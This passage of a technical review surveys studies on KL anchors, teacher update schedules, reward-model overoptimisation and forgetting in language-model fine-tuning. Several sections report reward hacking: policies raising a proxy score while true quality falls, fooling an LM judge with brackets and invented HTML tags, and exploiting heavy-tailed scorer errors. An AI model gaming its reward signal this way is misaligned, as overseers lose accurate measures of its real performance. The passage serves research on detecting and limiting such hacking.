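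Together, the two studies allow three comparisons between teachers of similar average age. A teacher that is fully refreshed every M steps has an average age of (M − 1)/2 steps. If the teacher is a running average of the weights that takes in a share α of new weights at each step, its average age is (1 − α)/α steps.

| Study | Moved in blocks | Moving average | Mean age of both | Scores: blocks, average |
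|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 100 steps | Fully, every 50 steps | 4% per step | About 24 steps | 0.755, 0.713 |
| Guo and colleagues, 100 steps | Fully, every 20 steps | 10% per step | About 9 steps | 0.629, 0.645 |
| Wang and colleagues, 50 steps | 40%, every 10 steps | 5% per step | About 19 steps | 71.8%, 65.3% |

Blocks scored higher in two of the three comparisons, and only the gap in the last row is large. The chemistry paper discusses only the pair in the top row. In the middle row the average scored slightly higher, although its output was much more random. Fixed periods may well help, but they do not reliably give a better result at the same age. The later collapse of the 50-step schedule also shows that they are not enough for a long run.

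### Why the studies disagree

The averaging rate accounts for some of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues call an average with 5 per cent new weights per step slow, while Wang and colleagues call the same rate fast. Both found it worse than a frozen teacher on mathematics. Wang and colleagues also tried slower rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. The mean score on six benchmarks was then between 68.4 and 69.1 per cent, compared with about 68.5 for the frozen teacher and 63.7 at the 5 per cent rate. Kim and colleagues might therefore have found little difference from a frozen teacher if they had used a rate of 1 per cent. When Wang and colleagues trained on science questions, all the rates up to 2 per cent again gave nearly the same score as a frozen teacher.

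The rate cannot fully explain the results, because the pattern changed with the task. After training on tool use, the frozen teacher scored 68.2 per cent, the 1 per cent average 64.8 and the 5 per cent average 67.2. Tool-use responses are short and follow a fixed format, so they contain less hesitation for training to remove and fewer tokens over which a teacher's errors can accumulate.

Wang and colleagues also tested this explanation more directly. They usually don't train the model on the reasoning that comes before the answer. When they included it in mathematics training, the AIME score was 38.1 per cent with a frozen teacher, 37.7 with a 1 per cent average and 8.1 with a 5 per cent average. After the same change in tool-use training, all three teachers gave AIME scores between 53 and 54 per cent. A fast-moving teacher therefore did far more harm when guiding long reasoning. It still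 did some harm in tool-use training, where the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 56.7 per cent with the frozen teacher to 50.1 with the 5 per cent average.

The variety of problems also matters. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores, and its responses were up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. The full chemistry set contains only six main kinds of question, so a model can safely become more confident there. This may be why Guo and colleagues could improve on a frozen teacher by refreshing the teacher three times.

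The effect of the teacher's information is harder to separate from the effect of the task. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, cutting the reasoning from the solution and keeping only the final write-up reduced the damage. Robert and Qader also cite an experiment in which a critique that corrected only the wrong steps of a response beat the full reference solution by 5.3 points. Both results show that the information affects how well self-distillation works, but neither shows that it changes which update schedule is best.

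The information given to the teacher can also change during training, even when the teacher's weights stay frozen. When it consists of the policy's own successful responses, shorter responses give the teacher less information. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why, with a frozen teacher, Qwen3-8B's responses first became much shorter and then regained some of their length. A frozen teacher may therefore limit growing confidence more than a moving one does.

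None of these studies varied the teacher's information and update schedule together. Robert and Qader say that comparing update schedules with the information held fixed is an open problem. They set aside Guo and colleagues' study, saying its teacher had no extra information, but that paper's appendix describes a teacher that saw successful responses or feedback, so the study does make this comparison, though for only one kind of information.

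Run length alone can reverse the ranking. On chemistry, the 50-step schedule was best at 100 steps and worst at 300. Wang and colleagues succeeded with a refresh every ten steps, but their runs ended at step 50, after only four refreshes that could affect the result, so they don't show that the schedule would work in a longer run. When Guo and colleagues used the same interval for 100 steps, it scored 0.669, slightly below the frozen teacher's 0.697.

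Step counts are also a poor measure of the amount of training. Wang and colleagues generated 256 responses per step and Guo and colleagues generated 64, so Wang's 50 steps used 12,800 responses and Guo's 300 steps used 19,200. The shorter run had two-thirds as much data but far fewer chances for a bad refresh. Wang and colleagues also trained on a series of tasks, where the model with the 5 per cent average eventually collapsed into repeating a single formatting command.

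## Testing whether the anchor prevents reward hacking

Most scorers are easier to exploit than the exact-answer checks in the chemistry runs. The usual argument for a KL penalty is that it limits the damage a faulty scorer can do. Experiments only partly support this, and how much the penalty helps depends largely on how wrong the scorer is and where its errors occur.

### Why a reward model fails far from its data

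A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, usually both written by the initial model, with a label showing which one people preferred. It learns to predict these labels by assuming that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score for a response and σ is the function from the DPO loss. The labels provide very little information about responses that look nothing like those in the pairs.

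Suppose the initial model writes answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones tend to be better because they contain more. A reward model can fit all its data by adding a little to the score for every extra word. If training pushes the policy to write 1,000-word answers, the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses answer length as its example, and mentions policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

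A penalty for diverging from the initial model is meant to keep the policy's responses similar to those in the labelled pairs. Once the anchor moves, the penalty no longer does this, and the policy can drift towards kinds of responses on which the reward model has never been checked.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of these pairs. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with PPO against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

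The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d · ( a − b · log d ),

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The gold score is back where it started at log d = a/b, which means that d has grown by a factor of 2.7 since the peak and the KL by a factor of 7.4. A larger proxy has a smaller b, so its peak is higher and comes later. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

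None of these runs had a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, the team added one at several strengths, and the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much like ending the run sooner. At a given KL, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised runs but no higher gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

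PPO's built-in limit on how far the policy moves from a recent version seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit KL penalty, and the researchers could not explain why. But the policy still drifted from the initial model. Without the explicit penalty, the KL divergence between the two grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it does when small updates all point in the same direction.

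The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula to results from methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the better judge. The formula has half the error of a simple quadratic fit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It derives a new law that includes the amount of preference data and explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

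### The test to run

A developer can find out whether an anchor helps on a particular task by comparing runs with different anchors as follows:

1. Save snapshots of each run at regular intervals, along with the initial model.
2. Have every snapshot answer the same prompts, none of them from the training set.
3. Score the answers with the proxy and with a better judge that played no part in training. This could be a larger reward model, an exact checker or a group of people.
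4. Estimate each snapshot's KL from the initial model, even if the run's own anchor has moved.
5. Plot the judge's score against the KL, and then against the proxy reward.

If two anchors produce the same curve on the first plot, they differ only in where they stop the policy, as penalties of different strengths did in 2022. A developer could then get the same result more easily by choosing a snapshot. If one curve lies above the other, that anchor leads to better policies at the same distance. The second plot shows hacking directly, as a judge's score that levels off or falls while the proxy reward rises.

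Neither plot is enough alone. A policy that rewords every answer without changing its quality moves far on the first plot but not on the second. Methods also differ greatly in how much KL they need for a similar gain. Picking the best of 60,000 samples moves a model only 10 nats from the initial model, while reinforcement learning needs far more. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

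Averages can also hide reward hacking that affects only a few responses. If 2 per cent of responses each receive 10 undeserved points from the proxy, the average proxy reward rises by only 0.2. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) therefore compares the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. In its runs, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL. A developer without the tools for this comparison can do a similar check by reading the responses with the largest gap between proxy and judge scores.

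### Resets against a fixed penalty on summaries

Ackermann and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for anchor resets. The task was summarising Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, from which the team trained a proxy for each policy. They used a variant of GRPO, reset the anchor every 200 steps and tuned β separately with and without resets. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summary for the same post:

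| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO a great deal on three of the four models and made no real difference on the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one with a fixed penalty. When gold score was plotted against KL from the initial model for Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets, so moving the anchor did more than change the stopping point on this task. The listed β values run from 0.03 to 0.08 for the fixed penalty and from 0.2 to 0.4 for the runs with resets.

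The β/k equivalence cannot account for the difference, but the way the code computes the penalty might. The team put the penalty in the loss using k3, the standard estimator in TRL, a widely used training library. The gradient of k3 is reliable only near the anchor, and each reset brings the policy and the anchor together again. Some of the gain may therefore come from avoiding a faulty gradient. Repeating the experiment with k2 in the loss would show how much.

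Longer intervals between resets gave a better trade-off between gold score and KL, but they need many more steps. Resets did little for DPO, with changes from −1.4 to +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose faults a reset could avoid. But DPO still overoptimises, so if they are right, its overoptimisation must arise in a way that resets do not correct.

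### A closer result on general instructions

The advantage mostly disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the training preferences and also judged the final responses against reference answers:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
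| Fixed penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |

Both kinds of anchor beat no penalty at every model size. At 3 billion parameters, the fixed penalty was 3.6 points ahead of resets, while at the smaller sizes the two were within half a point of each other. The runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps, and the team stopped them early if the training win rate stopped improving. Resetting every 200 steps allows two to four resets in runs of that length, which may be too few to show much benefit.

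The team ran the procedure two more times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a new initial model and a new reward model each time. Resets scored 2.8 points below the fixed penalty in one run, 0.5 below in another and 3.9 above in the third. They won only with the most accurate of the three reward models. If resets mainly guarded against a faulty reward model, their advantage should have been greatest with the least accurate one. Three runs are too few to settle this, but they give no reason to rely on resets when the reward model is poor.

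### When the scorer is easy to fool

The most dramatic result in the paper concerns a fixed penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with two kinds of scorer. One was a program that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a language model that read the problem, the correct answer and the response, and then gave a score from 1 to 5. In both cases the response could also earn points for its format. An exact check on test problems gave the true accuracy:

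| Scorer in training | Model | Before training | No penalty | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems without a KL penalty, but improved by 18 points with β at 0.05. Some policies fooled the judge by adding many brackets and invented HTML tags. An initial model would very rarely write these, so a KL penalty is well suited to stopping this kind of hack.

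The estimate of how much the penalty helped the larger model comes from one run with the penalty and one without. The smaller model had three runs per setting, but its gain of 3.5 points is within the spread of those runs. The language model used as the judge was also weak, with about as many parameters as the larger policy and more than the smaller one. When an exact check replaced the judge, the penalty made the smaller model 7.9 points worse. Switching to the exact check raised accuracy more than adding the penalty did, so a developer who can improve the scorer should do that first.

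In the unpenalised runs with the smaller model, true accuracy peaked early while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer who tested snapshots on a few hundred problems with known answers would have seen the hacking begin and could have kept an earlier snapshot. The team did not try resetting the anchor on these problems. If they had reset it after the policy had learned to add the tags, the penalty for adding them would have been small, so the results for the fixed penalty do not apply to a moving anchor.

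### Why resets might find better policies

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains on summaries to the shape of the proxy reward near the policy. Suppose two responses differ only in formatting, yet the proxy scores one much higher. Their true quality is presumably similar, so the proxy must be wrong about at least one. A policy at such a sharp peak is exploiting an error, which is less likely on a broad plateau, where small changes hardly affect the score.

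Their argument has three steps. Training that keeps the gradient small favours flat regions in the space of weights. Under certain assumptions, flatness in the weights implies that small changes to the responses do not change the reward much either. Finally, a policy that often produces sharp pairs must have an inaccurate reward model. For the last step they prove that

excess loss ≥ 2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P.

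The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. P is the probability that two responses from the policy lie within a distance δ of each other while their proxy scores differ by more than K. L is the most that true quality can change per unit of distance, and K must be larger than Lδ. Suppose that true quality can differ by at most 0.5 between responses within δ of each other (Lδ = 0.5), and that 10 per cent of sampled pairs are this close but have proxy scores that differ by more than 2 (P = 0.1, K = 2). The excess loss is then at least 2 · (0.88 − 0.62)² · 0.1, or about 0.013.

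The team tracked a Pythia 1B run to see whether resets work this way. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient grew. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, and random changes to the weights reduced the reward by less than before. The reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell at the same time, so the reward model was more accurate when the next interval began. If this is why resets help, the useful part of each interval comes after the reward has stopped rising. A developer who resets at the first sign of a plateau, as some recipes recommend, would miss that part. A very small β might also prevent the benefit, since the policy may never settle between resets.

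Several quantities fell together in this one run, but the measurements don't establish which of them causes the others. Stronger evidence that flatness helps comes from a method that penalises the size of the gradient directly and uses no anchor. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it reached 59.2 per cent on AlpacaFarm, compared with 52.8 for the fixed penalty. On the mathematics problems with the language model as judge, it reached 67.8 per cent, compared with 55.5. The method computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it and computes it again to measure the change. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The method's success makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't prove that resets work in the same way.

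The proof also assumes that responses vary continuously and that the policy spreads them around an average in a bell curve, neither of which is true of text. The assumption that similar responses have similar quality suits summaries better than mathematics, where one wrong digit can ruin an otherwise identical answer. Ackermann and colleagues add that the proxy might be flat and wrong in some regions. A reward model that overvalues length could be an example, because adding or removing a few words changes the score only slightly. The gradient there would be small, so the policy would look safe.

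### Renewing the reward model

Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model can also keep a scorer accurate. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds with fresh reward models together cover the distance d, the final gold score is b · d · log k higher than after a single run over the same distance. At the peak of a single long run, the gain is b · d, so dividing that distance into four rounds would multiply the gain by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that distances add across rounds.

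Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxies had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. In each round, they gathered new preferences on 1,000 instructions and finished with 6,000 steps of PPO. They compared three starting points for the policy in each round: the initial model, the policy from the previous round, and a point partway between the previous round's starting and final weights.

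In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the initial model. A reward model trained on so few comparisons was bound to be weak. What happened next depended on the starting point:

| Start of each round | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Initial model | Improved with each round and gave the best final scores |
| Partway between | Improved steadily on average, but did not rescue the worst runs |
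| Last policy | Overoptimised again in the second round, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth |

Keeping the labels from all rounds gave the best results for policies that started from the initial model. Runs that combined labels in the same way as the last-policy runs but started from the initial model improved every time, so the labels did not cause the last-policy runs to fail. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to lost variety, since a policy that nearly always gives the same kind of response produces few alternatives for a better reward model to reward.

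Their β was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowers the reward by just 0.02 points. The study therefore tests the effect of where each round starts, but gives little evidence about where to place a strong anchor. It also doesn't contradict the estimate from the formula, because the formula assumes that each round covers a short distance and stops, while these rounds ran far past the peak. With larger reward models, the intermediate starting point did much better, and Wolf and colleagues expect it might catch up with the initial model after more rounds.

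Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the last policy and did well, without renewing the reward model. But they had about 278,000 labelled pairs and a β thousands of times larger, so their policies were in much better condition at each reset. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer can safely build on the last policy only if it hasn't already been damaged, because improving the reward model afterwards may not repair the damage.

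### Rare responses with enormous scores

Even a strong penalty can fail if the scorer sometimes makes huge errors. The title of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if the initial model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

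For example, suppose the probability that a response scores above t is 1/t². A policy can raise the share of responses scoring above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand. This adds about 2 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the anchor of only 0.006 nats. If the policy instead raises the share scoring above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million, it gains the same 2 points with a divergence of only 0.00001 nats. The optimum from the earlier formula does not exist here, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β.

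With a light tail, such as when the probability of scoring above t is exp(−t), a larger t no longer gives more reward per nat of KL divergence. The same kind of change adds about 1 point and about 1 nat, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues also show that when error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

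Real reward models may not have heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues tested whether they do. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two reward models, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with one of them. The results were consistent with light tails, though one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

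Capping the reward eliminates the problem of runaway errors, and an exact check or a score from 1 to 5 is already capped. But a cap does not protect against other errors. The judge that reduced mathematics accuracy to 1.9 per cent also had a maximum score.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies with low KL exist, not that training will find one. An optimiser that learns from sampled responses is unlikely to sample a response that appears once in a million. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about recipes that hold the KL at a fixed target, as an adaptive β does. Once the policy reaches the target, it can still raise the reward by making its hacks more extreme, and it may give up real quality to fit them within the target.

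Another objection, from a participant in a forum discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, is that almost any outcome is possible, good or bad, if error and quality are not independent. Kwa and colleagues agree that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Their more hopeful result depends on it, but their result about zero KL and unlimited reward does not.

A different divergence can close the gap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

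log( Σ π(y)^α · π₀(y)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

This divergence penalizes raising very small probabilities more heavily. With α = 2, the divergence for the change in the example is about 0.69 nats whether t is a thousand or a million. For a class of heavy tails somewhat lighter than the one in the example, the paper proves that limiting this divergence also limits the reward.

### Hacks that the initial model already finds likely

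Harmful behaviour does not require huge errors if the initial model already gives it a reasonable probability. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a question on the forum LessWrong, sets out the optimistic view that a model should rarely leap to a bizarre solution unless similar ones have already been rewarded, because modern training changes the probabilities of actions a little at a time. The answer there is that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, so it prevents gibberish, but a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to an outrageous hack.

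Limits on each update make sudden leaps less likely, but a shortcut that starts at 1 per cent can still become common through a series of small steps. Ziegler and colleagues' sign error, which produced fluent and explicit text, fits the answer well. The question's author also points out that the limit should apply to the change in outcomes, because a small change in actions does not guarantee a small change in outcomes.

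*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal reason for doubt. The anchor is a model that imitates people, and in an unfamiliar situation its predictions of what they would do are uncertain. It therefore gives some probability to things they would never do, especially to simple patterns, which are hard to rule out. Reinforcement learning can pick out one of these patterns and amplify it. For an idealised imitator, Cohen and colleagues prove that a near-optimal policy can have a KL from the imitator below a certain limit. This limit depends on how briefly one can describe both the goal and some event that has never happened before, and on one other quantity. It does not grow with how long the policy then misbehaves. More training data for the imitator hardly helps, since simple events that have never happened before keep turning up.

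Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, for both sides of a conversation. Reinforcement learning trained the teacher's side, while the original model wrote the student's replies. The reward was how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and an empty reply earned 0.5. The researchers could not find a constant β that worked. Either a high reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found it, or the policy never learned anything. They instead gave the teacher a strict total KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

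With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget on the first few silences, after which the original model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost no KL. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model better than the 10-nat policy 85 per cent of the time and better than the 20-nat policy 89 per cent of the time. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, which would look tiny on a training dashboard. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were at least as frequent, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL. Resetting the anchor to the silent policy would make matters worse, because the whole budget would then be available for the next undesirable pattern.

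The theory concerns an imitator that no one can build, and the experiment confirms only part of it. The proof requires behavior that is simple because it is well rewarded, but the silence in the experiment was simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues do not want to abandon KL. They show that a limit on total variation is worse, since it raises the probability of only the highest-reward actions, even with a perfectly trustworthy anchor. A finite KL at least rules out any action to which the anchor gives zero probability.

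Cohen and colleagues propose changing the anchor instead. Their anchor would give each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible account of how the demonstrators behave. If one of those accounts is correct, a policy is at least as close to the demonstrators as it is to this anchor. When the accounts differ too much for any action to be acceptable, the system has to ask a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an anchor for a language model. Several separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the same possibility might be missing from all the models.

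## Measuring how much of the original behaviour is kept

A model can avoid every known shortcut and still lose abilities that its training never scored. A developer can detect this loss only by testing those abilities, because the metrics that training code reports by default can look normal throughout.

### What to measure

The most direct test is to run older benchmarks on each checkpoint. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Each score should be checked separately, because the average can rise even when some scores fall. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics by self-distillation, its average over ten benchmarks rose from 61.6 to 64.3 per cent, while its score on logic puzzles fell from 81.6 to 74.5.

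The measured loss also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In the same study, scores mostly improved on tests that closely resembled the training task and mostly held steady on very different ones. The clearest losses were on partly related tests. Scores on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, fell after self-distillation on any of four subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that performance drops most on partly related tasks because training changes how the model handles them without improving its answers. But GPQA accounts for four of the six losses they list, so it may just be unusually sensitive.

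Small benchmarks are noisy. On a 30-question competition, one answer is worth more than three percentage points, and Robert and Qader cite gaps of up to 15 points between two random seeds. A score can also drop because of a change in format, if the model still solves the problem but puts its answer where the automatic check misses it. Reading some of the failed responses will usually show whether the format is the cause.

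The KL divergence from the initial model can reveal changes that no benchmark covers. To track it, the developer has the initial model answer a few hundred varied prompts once, then computes the probability of those same responses under every later snapshot. The average of log π₀(y) − log π(y), where π₀ is the initial model and π is the snapshot, estimates KL(π₀ ‖ π). This takes little compute because the snapshots don't generate any text. The prompts should include unrelated requests as well as the training task.

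A model's solutions can become less varied without its average accuracy falling. Suppose one model solves every problem in half of its attempts, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50 per cent with a single attempt. With 16 attempts at each problem, the first solves nearly all of them and the second still solves half. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt score from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent but lowered its score with 16 attempts from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. Measuring the randomness of individual tokens did not reveal this loss, because the self-distilled model's tokens were more random than those of a model trained with GRPO, even though its solutions were less varied.

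If people or other models monitor the written reasoning, its readability also needs to be tested. One option is to show a reader part of the reasoning and ask them to predict the final answer.

### Why a recent anchor hides lost behaviour

Suppose the initial model asks a clarifying question in half of its replies to vague requests. Each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its anchor. The reward slightly favours immediate answers, and each round halves the odds that the model asks a question.

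| Rounds completed | Replies with a question | KL from the recent anchor (nats) | KL(policy ‖ initial) | KL(initial ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.009 | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0000003 | 0.69 | 6.24 |

As with the growing shortcut in the earlier example, the divergence from the recent anchor soon becomes too small to serve as a warning, because a behaviour that has nearly disappeared cannot change the output much by becoming rarer.

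Most penalties use KL(policy ‖ initial). If the initial model shows a behaviour in half of its replies, this measure rises as fine-tuning makes the behaviour rarer, but it levels off at 0.69 nats. Its value is therefore almost the same whether the behaviour survives in one reply in 1,000 or one in a million. How rare the behaviour has become matters for restoring it, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what it samples. KL(initial ‖ policy) keeps rising as the behaviour becomes rarer, so it distinguishes the two cases.

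### Forgetting rose with distance from the initial model

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. They trained some with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained others with supervised fine-tuning, which for mathematics and chemistry meant imitating solutions written by larger models. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning scored almost the same as before on older tasks, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning scored lower. On mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the older tasks. A model that controls a robot arm showed the same pattern.

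The researchers then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of which method caused it. The best was KL(initial ‖ policy) on prompts from the new task. It had an R² of 0.96 in a small image network that was trained to sort digits into odd and even, then tested on how well it still recognised clothing. The same kind of fit across the language models gave an R² of 0.71, which leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

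In the image experiment, KL(policy ‖ initial) did almost as well, at 0.93. Total variation reached 0.80, and measures based on changes in the weights or internal activations reached at most 0.58. Counting how many weights have changed is also unreliable. Other researchers reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of them, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding in the 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, performance was identical, and the weights that had seemed unchanged also changed.

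A measurement on the new task can predict losses on old ones, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model is able to do. But nobody has explained this link, and it doesn't establish how many nats of divergence are safe. A developer still has to find out how much forgetting goes with a given divergence for a particular model and task.

### Why reinforcement learning moved less

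Suppose the initial model answers a question correctly by method A in 30 per cent of responses and by method B in 10 per cent, and is wrong in the rest. If training rewards both methods equally, it ideally removes the errors and keeps the three-to-one ratio, so A rises to 75 per cent and B to 25. The trained model is then 0.92 nats from the initial model, measured as KL(policy ‖ initial). Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that always use method B reaches the same accuracy but ends 2.3 nats away.

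Shenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, with a right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning converges to the perfect policy closest to the initial model. The proof relies on an assumption about the range of policies a model can represent. Neural networks do not generally meet this assumption, so for language models the result explains the tendency but does not guarantee it.

Experiments support the idea that the source of the training responses matters. A method that trained only on the model's own correct responses behaved much like GRPO, even though it learned nothing from mistakes. Another method trained on both correct and incorrect responses from outside sources, and it caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. In the image task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused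 less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the protection against forgetting comes from staying close to the original model rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

None of the reinforcement learning runs on language models or the robot used a KL penalty, and sampling from the current policy was enough to keep the model close to its starting point. But each language run made only one pass over its data, and a tendency towards nearby solutions does not limit how far a model moves when the reward keeps rising, as Ramé and colleagues' run without a penalty showed. The study also does not show how much more a penalty would have preserved in the language models, since only the image network was trained with one.

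### Four tasks in a row

Wang and colleagues tested retention over a longer sequence. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, then science, then tool use and finally programming, and ran all the benchmarks after each stage. The table gives its scores on the AIME competition problems and on a tool-use test:

| Last stage completed | AIME, GRPO | AIME, frozen teacher | AIME, 5% average | Tool use, GRPO | Tool use, frozen teacher |
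|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Mathematics | 44.7% | 56.4% | 34.4% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Science | 54.9% | 49.3% | 21.3% | 52.1% | 48.5% |
| Tool use | 56.2% | 41.1% | 0.0% | 58.7% | 37.4% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 9.9% |

A model trained by self-distillation from a frozen teacher learned mathematics faster than one trained with GRPO, but then lost nearly all of the gain. Its tool-use score fell even during the stage that trained tool use. When 5 per cent of the model's new weights were mixed into the teacher at every step, the model stopped producing usable answers. The GRPO model kept improving on AIME. Its average over ten benchmarks rose from 61.6 per cent before training to 69.9 per cent, while the average of the model with the frozen teacher fell to 52.6 per cent.

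The losses were uneven. The model with the frozen teacher finished at 70.7 per cent on science questions, well above GRPO's 61.9. The AIME score also reflects more than mathematical skill, since self-distillation on science alone raised it to 55.6 per cent in a separate run, almost as high as self-distillation on mathematics did. The later stages probably damaged a more general ability, such as organising a long answer.

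The "frozen" teacher had an update rate of zero, but the published settings don't specify whether the team copied the current model into it at the start of each stage, which affects what can be concluded about fixed anchors. If the teacher kept the initial weights throughout, a fixed teacher failed to preserve the earlier skills. If each stage began with a new copy, the teacher was reset three times and could have passed on damage from the previous stage.

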